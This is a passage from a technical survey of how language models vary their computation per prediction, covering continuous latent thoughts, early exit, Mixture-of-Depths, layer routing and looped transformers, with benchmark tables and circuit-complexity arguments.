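Later models can carry out many more steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total for a list of words, which required neither planning nor outside knowledge. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one response. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by using separate calls to a small model for each move and choosing among the answers by vote. The result shows that a long series of very short computations can be reliable if something corrects the errors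 along the way, but not that the model could have planned the solution, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task.

### Continuous thoughts

A written token passes on very little of what a model has computed. Choosing one entry from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which skips the token and uses the top layer's vector as the next input. Each continuous thought adds the depth of one full pass through the model, as a written token does.

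Nobody knows in advance what the vectors should contain, so the training starts from written reasoning and removes it gradually:

1. The model learns to write out all the steps and then the answer.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts and train the model to produce the remaining steps and the answer.
3. They replace the second step as well, and continue until little or no written reasoning remains.

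Only the remaining text counts towards the training objective, so the continuous thoughts can take any form that helps predict it. But each thought depends on the one before, so the passes have to run one after another during training. With written reasoning, the full text is already available, so a transformer can process all its tokens in parallel.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school maths problems (GSM8k) and on a logic task called ProsQA, in which the model has to find a route through a graph of statements:

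| Training method | School maths | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On maths, Coconut did much worse than written reasoning, though it used about 8 tokens and thoughts per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. It clearly beat the versions without continuous thoughts, so the thoughts helped. On ProsQA, most of Coconut's large apparent advantage over written reasoning comes from the training schedule rather than extra depth, because a model that went through the same gradual training without any thoughts did almost as well.

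Hao and colleagues suggested that one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. When they converted the thoughts into token probabilities, several branches of the graph often had substantial probability. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, supports this in theory. A two-layer transformer can decide whether a route exists using as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its vertices. The best construction known for written tokens needs about *n*² tokens for a graph with *n* vertices.

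It is less certain whether trained models work like this. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues altered Coconut's continuous thoughts and found that the answers changed little. They also found that the models relied on shortcuts in the data. This fits the ProsQA results obtained without continuous thoughts.

Coconut doesn't really provide variable computation either. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to stop thinking, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that instead. The thoughts also add to the opaque serial depth described above.

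### The token or the answer

Gladstone and colleagues argue that chain of thought isn't enough for System 2 thinking because each token still gets the same computation, written thoughts are discrete, and chain of thought is a procedure applied to a model from outside instead of an ability learned in ordinary pretraining. They add that reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the answers. The usual reply is that the answer is the prediction that matters, and a model can use ten tokens for one answer and ten thousand for another. Gladstone and colleagues themselves accepted in 2024 that chain of thought gives a model extra depth for every token it writes.

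How hard a token is to predict depends on what the model has already written, which the objection about equal computation per token overlooks. In 4,817 × 6,392, the thousands digit is hard to predict straight after the question, but easy once the model has written down the column's sum and the carry. Reasoning turns one hard prediction into a series of easier ones, and Li and colleagues' theorem shows that this can work for any problem in P with only one gate per token. A fixed amount of computation per token therefore doesn't limit which of these problems a model can solve, provided it can write enough tokens.

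The objection is more convincing about reliability and efficiency. A model may still fail to split up a step that is too hard for one pass, and it uses as much computation on each "the" in its reasoning as on the token that decides the answer. Variable depth per token could help with both problems, but it would supplement chain of thought rather than replace it.

The gap between 17 bits for a token and 65,536 for a vector overstates what a model loses by writing discrete tokens. The model can still use the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, so only the path from the top layer back to the bottom is limited to 17 bits. Discrete tokens may also make long chains more reliable, because choosing one exact token removes small inaccuracies that could build up in a series of vectors. Coconut's lower score on maths does not suggest that discreteness is the main obstacle there. The objection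 to discrete tokens is stronger for images, video and movement, where words record partial results poorly.

The objection about training is partly right, but it concerns how models acquire the ability, not what they can compute once they have it. Programs can check a sum or run a piece of code much more easily than they can judge an essay, and Gladstone and colleagues cite evidence that training on checkable answers often makes models worse at tasks such as writing. But models can also learn from worked solutions, as Feng and colleagues' models did. Huang and colleagues' model improved by learning from its own solutions, although only on an artificial task.

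Gladstone and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning patterns it already had. Shojaee and colleagues' results are mixed on this. On an older set of maths problems, models without reasoning training did about as well as reasoning models when given enough attempts to use the same total number of tokens. On medium-sized puzzles they did worse, which suggests that the training added something repeated attempts couldn't supply.

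When a model can take its time over a question, it seems better to measure computation per answer than per token, because the amount used for any single word doesn't matter. The token or video frame is the better unit when each prediction has to be useful as soon as it appears. A robot that must choose a movement every few milliseconds can't write a thousand tokens first, so if one movement is harder to choose than the next, the extra computation has to happen inside that prediction.

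## Skipping layers on easy tokens

The most direct way to vary the computation within a single prediction is to skip some layers when the token is easy. Du and colleagues found that a very small model can reproduce over 90% of a large model's tokens, which suggests that skipping layers could save a lot of computation.

### Early exit

In early exit, a model takes its prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the layers above it. Ordinary models are poorly suited to this. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 1 7B, which has 32 layers, on completing a short Python function. It applied the model's final readout matrix after every layer to see which token the model would have chosen there. Tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which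 looks easy to predict, needed all 32. Elsewhere, the top candidate was "range" by layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

Normal training judges only the last layer's prediction, so nothing pushes the model to finish early, and the readout matrix never learns to interpret the vectors of earlier layers. The remedy is to train every layer to predict the next token. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, minimised a weighted average of the prediction errors at all *L* layers:

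loss = Σ ωᵢ × lossᵢ, where ωᵢ = *i* / (1 + 2 + … + *L*).

With eight layers, the last layer has a weight of 8/36 and the first has 1/36. This weighting keeps the full model nearly as good as usual. Elhoushi and colleagues also dropped layers at random during training, and they dropped later layers more often so that the model would depend on them less.

The model also needs a rule for when to exit. Schuster and colleagues' method, CALM, computes a confidence score after each layer and stops at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores:

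- **The gap between the two most probable tokens.** If layer 3 gives "of" a probability of 0.93 and the runner-up 0.02, the gap is 0.91, and a model with a threshold of 0.8 exits.
- **Agreement between layers.** The score is the cosine similarity between a token's vectors before and after a layer, which is close to 1 when the layer has changed the vector's direction very little.
- **A small classifier.** It learns to predict whether the current top candidate is the one that the last layer would choose.

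Other exit rules use only the top candidate's probability, as in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), or the entropy −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

In CALM, the user chooses how much worse the output may get. The method tries lower and lower thresholds on sample prompts and keeps the lowest one that still passes a statistical test for staying within that limit. This guarantees, with 95% probability, that the average loss of quality on similar prompts stays within the limit.

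Elhoushi and colleagues use early exits to write a draft instead. The first few layers produce several tokens one at a time, the remaining layers check them all in parallel, and the model corrects any mistake before it continues. Every token in the final text has passed through all the layers. The speedup comes from checking several tokens at once rather than from doing less arithmetic.

Once a layer changes a token's vector little enough, *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) runs the token through copies of the remaining layers whose weights are rounded to 4 bits, so it also avoids skipping layers outright. These copies run 2.4 times as fast as the originals and supply the keys and values that later tokens need.

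### Mixture-of-Depths

With early exit, a token that leaves the stack doesn't come back. In Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, a token can skip a layer in the middle and rejoin at the next one. Each routed layer has a fixed capacity *k*, the number of tokens it processes. A router multiplies each token's vector *x* by a learned vector *w* to get a score *r* = *w*·*x*. The *k* tokens with the highest scores go through the layer *f*, and the others pass by unchanged:

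new vector = *x* + *r* *f*(*x*) for the top *k* tokens, and *x* for the rest.

Multiplying the layer's output by *r* lets ordinary training adjust the router along with everything else. Suppose a layer with a capacity of 2 receives eight tokens:

| Token | The | ball | costs | five | cents | , | not | ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
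| Processed? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

The layer processes "costs" and "not", whose vectors the model uses to predict "five" and "ten". Its feedforward block runs twice instead of eight times. Attention makes 3 comparisons instead of 36, because it compares each processed token only with itself and earlier processed tokens. The capacity fixes the total work in advance, which suits the hardware, and the router only selects which tokens the layer processes.

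Selecting the two highest-scoring tokens works in training, when the whole text is available, but not when the model writes one token at a time. When the model has written "The ball costs five cents," the comma has the second-highest score so far. In training, the same comma misses the top two because the next word, "not", scores higher. The model can't compute the score of "not" first, because it needs the comma's vector to predict that word.

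Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. The first adds a term to the training objective that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top *k* and below 0.5 for the others, so that the model can later compare each token's output with 0.5 instead of with the outputs of other tokens. The added term changed the main objective by 0.2% to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict whether a token will be in the top *k*, which doesn't affect the main objective. Its predictions soon became at least 97% accurate, and the models lost little quality when they used these predictions to generate text.

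The best results came from routing every other layer with a capacity of 12.5%, or 256 of 2,048 tokens. Choosing the tokens at random instead of with the learned router gave far worse results. Tokens that went through more layers tended to have more uncertain predictions. *X-MoD* (2026) argues that strict alternation between full and routed layers limits how far the method can scale, and spaces the full layers independently of the capacity. A model can then have more total parameters for about the same computation per token.

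### Mixture-of-Recursions

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) replace most of a model's layers with one shared block that each token goes through up to a fixed number of times. They tried two kinds of router. One selects tokens before each pass, choosing only from those that took the previous pass. For example, with nine tokens and a maximum of three passes, the block processes all nine, then six, then three, for an average of two passes per token. The other assigns each token its number of passes at the start.

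With up to three passes, selecting tokens before each pass averaged 42.6% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for deciding each token's number of passes at the start. This fits Moosa and colleagues' finding that early choices follow the progress of the computation less closely. But the router that decides at the start also tended to spread tokens unevenly over the different numbers of passes, which may explain some of the difference.

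The best model made up to two passes and had 167 million parameters. It reached 43.1%, compared with 42.3% for an ordinary model with 315 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation. It used less computation per token, so it could train on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When both trained on 20 billion, it still scored 42.9% and took 19% less time to train. At the smallest size tested, however, ordinary models did better than those with shared blocks.

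### Speed and quality

The developers of these methods report the following speeds:

| Method | Model | Speed relative to baseline | Quality | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CALM | 8-layer T5, summarising news | 3.5× the full model | Within a 5% tolerance | Estimate from hardware benchmarks |
| LayerSkip | Several Llama models | 1.34× to 2.16× the full model | Full model checks every token | Running time |
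| Mixture-of-Depths | 220 million parameters | About 1.6× an ordinary model of the same size | Slightly better | Running time of training steps |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, up to four passes | Based on a 360-million-parameter model | Up to 2.06× the ordinary model | 41.6% against 42.3% | Running time when generating |
| River-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 1.78× the full model | 74.4% against 78.2% | Running time, one text at a time |

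Skipping layers can save time even when it increases the amount of arithmetic. CALM used an average of only 1.73 of its 8 layers per token on the news summaries, but did twice as much arithmetic as running all 8 would have, because measuring the gap between the top two tokens requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer. It was still faster because the next layer can start during this scoring. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) estimates that scoring the vocabulary once in a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers.

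Most of River-LLM's speed comes from the 4-bit weights, not from choosing an exit for each token. Running every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits was slightly faster, at 1.88×, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. With a better rounding method, River-LLM scored 77.3% and the model with every layer at 4 bits scored 76.2%, so choosing exits added only about one point of accuracy.

Newer models may also have less to skip. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an exit rule that was given in advance how similar each layer's token scores were to the last layer's. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to about five points, Llama 2 7B could skip 2% to 5% of its layers, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B could skip less than 1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception and could skip 4% to 7%. Wei and colleagues also found that intermediate layers became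 less like the last one during training, presumably because the model was making fuller use of its depth.

Early exit could save more than these figures suggest, because the rule compares scores for the whole vocabulary, whereas an exit only has to produce the right token, and none of these models was trained for early exit. Shen and Zou estimated that with an added exit layer and ideal decisions about when to exit, Llama 3.2 1B could run 3.3 times as fast with a 6% loss of accuracy. Still, the results show that developers can't expect to save much by adding early exit to a current model without further training.

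### The same maximum depth

All of these methods leave a token's maximum depth unchanged. The 32-layer model in the earlier example stops after 8 layers on "the", but it can still use at most 32 layers on any token. In the best configuration of Mixture-of-Depths, a token in a 32-layer model uses between 16 and 32 layers, and 18 on average. Counting repeats, Bae and colleagues' models could apply about as many layers to a token as the ordinary models they were based on.

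The proof that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0 extends to models that skip layers. An exit rule that reads one token's vector adds another lookup table to each layer of the circuit. Choosing the top *k* tokens requires counting, for each token, how many others score higher, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Both rules deepen the circuit by a constant factor, regardless of input length. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a model that skips layers still fails to track the permutations of five objects once the sequence is long enough.

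Raposo and colleagues found that when the compute saved by skipping layers is used for a larger model, adding depth works better than adding width. If every other layer of a 56-layer model processes only 12.5% of tokens, each token passes through 28 + 3.5 = 31.5 layers on average, about as many as in an ordinary 32-layer model. Some tokens could still pass through all 56.

### Changing the depth of finished models

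Repeating layers does raise the maximum computation per prediction, and researchers have tried it on trained models. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) treats a trained model's layers as modules to skip or repeat for each input. A search can often find a sequence of layers that turns a wrong answer into a right one, but the search requires the right answer in advance. A sequel with almost the same title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), trains a small network called PoLar to predict a good sequence from the input.

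*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a small router to each layer, which chooses whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. The routers choose once per input text rather than once per token, and are trained on 4,000 examples found by search. On six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 2.25 points on the kinds of science and maths questions used to train the routers, but fell by an average of 0.85 points on eight other benchmarks.

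With the routers, a 3-billion-parameter model ran only 2% to 4% fewer layers. Heakl and colleagues measured 27% more tokens per second when the model processed one text at a time and 4% more when it processed 128 in parallel. Such a small reduction in layers would normally produce much less than a 27% gain, so something else probably contributed.

In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) retested the trained routers on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, using exam questions in 49 subjects. The models averaged 66.0% both without routing and with PoLar, 62.3% with Heakl and colleagues' routers, and 44.5% with MindSkip, which skips only attention.

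Štefánik and colleagues made the models write out the answer, whereas MindSkip's earlier good results came from ranking the given options. Multiple-choice tests can miss most of the damage from skipping layers, as Heakl and colleagues' comparison of five methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows. On multiple-choice exam questions, all five scored between 65.9% and 66.8%. On school maths, where the model has to write a solution, they ranged from 0.4% to 74.9%.

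Štefánik and colleagues had more success without training a router. For each subject, they searched for an order of layers that worked well on ten solved examples. They used the answer from this order only when the model was sufficiently more confident in it than in the answer from its usual order. This added 1.4 points on average. On abstract pattern puzzles, where guessing scores 20%, fitting the order to each puzzle's two or three examples raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 27% to 43% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 73% to 70%.

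Nearly all of the layer orders that corrected a wrong answer repeated a block of layers, and skipping alone almost never corrected one. We would expect this if the model had needed more steps, though the repeats added only a few. One extra pass over a short block roughly preserved overall accuracy, while further passes destroyed it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that accuracy also collapsed in the model tested after repeating any block with layers both before and after layer 6.

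Štefánik and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful layer orders of the same length and found that the unsuccessful ones tended to produce vectors unlike those the model's final stage normally receives. They suggest training models with repeated or missing layers so that later layers learn to handle such vectors.

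## Repeating layers: looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Developers train it with these repeats in place, whereas Štefánik and colleagues modified models that had already been trained. Looping addresses several of Gladstone and colleagues' objections to chain of thought, because the extra steps happen within a single prediction and work on continuous vectors, and the model learns them in ordinary pretraining.

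### How the loop works

Many recent designs follow Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on about 800 billion tokens. It makes a prediction in four stages:

1. The opening layers *P* turn the tokens *x* into vectors, *e* = *P*(*x*).
2. The model fills a working state *s*₀ with random numbers.
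3. The shared core *R* updates the state *r* times, *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁).
4. The closing layers *C* turn the last state into probabilities for the next token, *p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

For each token, *e* and the state are both vectors of 5,280 numbers. At the start of every loop, a learned matrix merges the two into one vector of the same length, which goes through the layers of the core. Geiping and colleagues compare using *e* in every loop to minimising a function by small steps. If the function depends on data, each step has to use the data again, or the result will depend only on the starting point.

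Huginn has two opening layers, four core layers and two closing layers. If the core loops *r* times, a token passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers. With 32 loops that is 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, and the opening and closing layers together have about as many. At 32 loops, the model therefore uses about 100 billion FLOPs per token, roughly as many as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. At 4 loops, it uses about 15 billion FLOPs per token. The user can choose the number of loops for each question without changing the model.

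This flexibility comes from the training method. Geiping and colleagues drew a new random number of loops for each training step, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average, and a few were far above it. Because the number varied, the model had to learn a state that was useful after many different numbers of loops.

Training a model with many loops can take a lot of memory. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, works backwards through the computation and needs the intermediate results of every layer. Geiping and colleagues went back through only the last eight loops, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation, so the memory needed for the core is the same whether the model runs 10 loops or 100. The opening layers still learn, because their output *e* enters each of those eight loops directly.

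### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The idea of reusing layers is much older than the transformer. According to *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 paper on backpropagation briefly proposed a network with the same weights at every layer. In 2018 Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which repeats one shared block and lets each token stop after a different number of repeats. The ALBERT model later shared one set of weights among all its layers, mainly to save memory. In 2023 Giannou and colleagues showed that a looped transformer with a constant number of layers can imitate a general-purpose computer.

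These were small models or theoretical constructions, and the training of Huginn showed that scaling them up is difficult. In the first large training run, each loop made the vectors of different tokens more alike until every token had the same vector. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run succeeded after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their vectors and lowered the learning rate.

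The finished model's accuracy depends heavily on the number of loops. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, its accuracy rose from 23% with 4 loops, no better than guessing, to 38% with 32. On school maths problems, where it wrote out its reasoning, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 42% of them with 32. Overall, it was about as good as the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many parameters, and worse than later versions.

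Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the core only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10% of the school maths problems and the single-pass model solved 2%. The two models had the same design and training data, but the looped one did about 16 times as much arithmetic per token when used with 32 loops. The comparison shows that looping helps, but not that it is the best use of that much computation.

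*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times, with no separate opening or closing layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and so applies 96 layers in total, while the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 and applies 192. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and training minimises the average error of these predictions, weighted by a learned probability of stopping at each loop. Training began with eight loops, but the error repeatedly spiked, so the researchers reduced the number to four.

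Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. The smaller Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 60% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67%, compared with 73% for Qwen3-4B. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes at least as much arithmetic as running 4 billion once, so Ouro saves memory rather than computation. The late stages of its training included a lot of maths and worked solutions, which makes it hard to tell how much of its lead in maths comes from looping.

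Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of looping in smaller experiments. Models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter with or without loops, but looped models were much better at combining facts. This fits the earlier point that a second pass through the layers should help with multi-hop questions.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs under equal conditions in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. Each model stored 28 layers, repeated some or all of them to apply 112 in total, and trained on 336 billion tokens. One ran all 28 layers four times, as Ouro does. The other had 8 opening layers, a core of 12 layers that ran eight times, and 8 closing layers. Separate opening and closing layers raised accuracy on competition maths from 21% to 33%. Feeding the input in again before every loop improved performance on programming and on following worked examples,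 but lowered accuracy on competition maths by about 4 points. Starting the loop from random numbers gave no consistent benefit. With all three features, the Huginn design beat the Ouro design on all ten benchmarks.

Developers can also convert an ordinary model into a looped one and continue training it. One method replaces the layers with a shared block and adds a small set of weights for each loop, so that the loops can differ slightly. Another, which Hegazy and colleagues attribute to Koishekenov and colleagues, repeats only the middle layers. They interpret a trained model's early layers as encoding the input, its middle layers as reasoning and its late layers as decoding the result.

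Conversion would avoid training from scratch, but the independent results are weak so far. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that McLeish and colleagues had converted. On school maths, the converted Llama 3.2 scored 15% with two loops, 14% with four and 13% with eight, while the converted OLMo 2 stayed close to 18%. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, both models scored about 4 points higher with eight loops than with two. The prompts contained no worked examples, which may have lowered the scores.

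### Loops compared with written reasoning

A loop and a written token both add a pass through the network, but a loop can update the vectors of all the tokens at once, while a written token adds only one new token. The difference shows up in a small calculation:

(3 + 5) × (2 + 4) + (7 − 1) × (9 − 6).

It has seven operations, and the longest series in which each needs the result of the one before has three. In the language of computation graphs, where each operation is a point and each arrow carries a result to the next operation, the graph has a size of seven and a depth of three. Suppose a loop can carry out any number of operations whose inputs are ready, and a written step can carry out one:

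| Loop | Results from the loop | The same results as written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8, 6, 6, 3 | Steps 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 48, 18 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 66 | Step 7 |

The number of loops grows with the graph's depth, while the number of written steps grows with its size. If each of the seven operations needed the result of the previous one, both methods would take seven steps. Predicting 100 new rows of a cellular automaton with 100 cells per row would take about 10,000 written steps, one per cell, but about 100 loops, because all the cells in a row can be updated at once but the rows have to be computed in order.

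Xu and Sato (2026) proved a general version of this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The class TCᵏ contains the problems that circuits with polynomially many gates, including majority gates, can solve at a depth proportional to (log *n*)ᵏ. TC0, the class that limits ordinary transformers, is the case *k* = 0. They showed that looped transformers with a number of loops proportional to (log *n*)ᵏ can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a transformer can't solve anything outside TCᵏ⁻¹.

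The proof for loops shows that looped transformers and circuits can simulate each other. One loop is a circuit of constant depth, so (log *n*)ᵏ loops form a circuit whose depth is proportional to (log *n*)ᵏ. Conversely, each loop can compute one level of any such circuit if the vectors are wide enough to hold all the circuit's gates.

The argument for the limit on written steps extends the earlier one about short chains. If *n* = 1,024 and *k* = 2, then log₂ *n* is 10 and the model writes 100 yes-or-no tokens, which can be divided into ten groups of ten. A circuit of constant depth can reproduce each group, as it can any chain that short. Ten such circuits in a row reproduce the whole chain, with a total depth proportional to log *n* instead of (log *n*)².

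Looped models are therefore strictly more powerful at these lengths if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, which theorists usually assume but haven't proved. The theorem also allows a different model for each input length, with a width that grows polynomially with that length. In an earlier paper, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), Xu and Sato had to assume that the computation never holds more than about *n* values at a time, because a looped model, unlike a written chain, adds no new tokens in which to store results.

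Counting steps ignores the extra arithmetic in each loop, but Xu and Sato defend the comparison on speed grounds. A model that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching stored data, which leaves the processors with spare capacity, so a loop may take no longer than writing a token. Their argument is reasonable for short inputs but less so for very long ones.

Written reasoning has an advantage over looping on some problems where random choices help. For example, it is generally infeasible to count exactly how many ways a map can be coloured so that no two neighbours match. For some counting problems, though, a program can estimate the answer closely by making random choices and checking how often they work. A model that samples its written tokens can run such a program. Xu and Sato proved that written reasoning can solve approximate counting and sampling problems that looped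 models cannot solve if they make no random choices. The advantage comes from randomness, so a looped model that also samples written tokens can have it too.

Combining the two methods could also shorten the written reasoning. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a transformer that loops *L* times per token and simulates *L* steps of a computer in those loops. It writes only every *L*-th state, so it needs 1/*L* as many tokens and 1/*L* the context length. They did no experiments, and they assume that the stored keys and values already contain the right data when the model starts. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because predicting the next written token gives no direct guidance on the steps in between. If it worked, the length of the written reasoning would no longer show how many serial steps the model had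 taken.

Loops don't yet fully replace written steps in existing models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that Huginn did considerably better on school maths when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on loops alone. The study also looked for intermediate results in Huginn's internal states during arithmetic and found little sign of orderly steps, though its methods might have missed them. Written reasoning also helped a two-loop programming model in *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which scored 35% on a set of programming problems, and 62% after further training to reason in writing first.

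### What an extra loop is worth

Looping through a block of layers takes as much computation as adding the same number of new layers, but it adds no parameters. Whether looping is worthwhile therefore depends on whether models are compared at equal parameter counts or equal computation. Hegazy and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that transformers with shared layers did better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary ones that used the same computation.

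Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference by training 116 models. Each token passed through 20 layers in every model, so models of the same width did almost the same arithmetic per token. The looped ones had two opening layers, two closing layers and a core that became smaller as the number of loops grew. One formula fitted the results for all of them:

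loss = *E* + *A* / (*N*₁ + *r*ᵠ*N*₂)ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ.

The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. *N*₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, *N*₂ is the number in the core, *r* is the number of loops and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The important one is φ. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the repeats would be useless if it were 0.

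They found that φ was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. The last column of this table compares the best models at each level of training computation:

| Loops | Distinct layers | Layers applied | Distinct blocks the core is worth | Perplexity above the ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 1.4 | 3–6% |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 1.9 | 5–8% |
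| 8 | 6 | 20 | 2.6 | 9–13% |

For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. The gap was about the same in a four-loop test that used roughly 20 times as much computation as the largest of the 116 runs.

φ depends on the model's design and training. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, probably because the early loops receive too little training signal. The loss still improved because training used less compute per token, which left room for more tokens. Hyperconnections, which give the model two parallel states to mix between loops, raised φ to 0.65. The ordinary model didn't get hyperconnections, so the comparison somewhat favors looping.

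Perplexity may understate the benefit of loops, because most tokens don't need many steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared a four-layer block looped up to 12 times with ordinary models of the same depth. In both kinds of model, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of depth. On simple reasoning tasks, it rose 1.19 times as fast with added loops as with new layers.

Huang, Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that the value of a loop depends on the task. They trained two ordinary models on the same data as their looped ones. One had 28 layers, like the looped model, and the other had 112 distinct layers, which gave it the same depth as the looped model and about the same arithmetic per token, but four times as many parameters:

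| Benchmark | 28 layers, run once | 28 layers, looped to 112 | 112 distinct layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 29% | 61% | 64% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 34% | 54% | 56% |
| Competition maths | 13% | 27% | 48% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| Trivia | 25% | 29% | 39% |

Looping recovered about 90% of the benefit of the extra layers on school maths and the mixed reasoning tasks, but only 28% on trivia. We would expect this if parameters mainly store facts and depth mainly helps to combine them. Competition maths fits this explanation less well, since looping recovered less than half of the benefit there. In mixture-of-experts models trained on 500 billion tokens, the looped version, with a quarter of the stored parameters, scored 84% on school maths against 81% for the 112-layer version, but it was still clearly worse on trivia.

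Huang, Shi and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, but their models were probably too small to show one. On present evidence, repeating layers helps about half as much as adding new ones for predicting text in general, and sometimes nearly as much as adding new ones for reasoning over material in the prompt.

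*Parcae* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with equal parameters and data, rather than equal computation. The looped models did better, and they matched ordinary models up to twice their size. The paper also reports that developers with more computation for training should increase loops and data together. After training, each extra loop shrinks the remaining room for improvement by a constant factor, so the first few loops bring most of the gain.

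*LoopCoder-v2* reached a more striking conclusion about the best number of loops. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained four programming models with 7 billion parameters each, all on the same 18 trillion tokens and with the same later tuning. Only the number of loops differed:

| Loops | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43.0% | 38.0% |
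| 2 | 64.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 34.3% |

The second loop greatly improved the model, but the third and fourth made it worse than having no loops. The models had equal parameters and data, but the two-loop model did about twice as much arithmetic per token as the one-loop model, so a fairer test of looping would include an ordinary model with twice as many layers. The decline after two loops seems to come partly from a shortcut that makes these loops faster. Ouro benefited from four loops and Huginn from 32, so two is unlikely to be the best number for looped models in general.

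### Running more loops than in training

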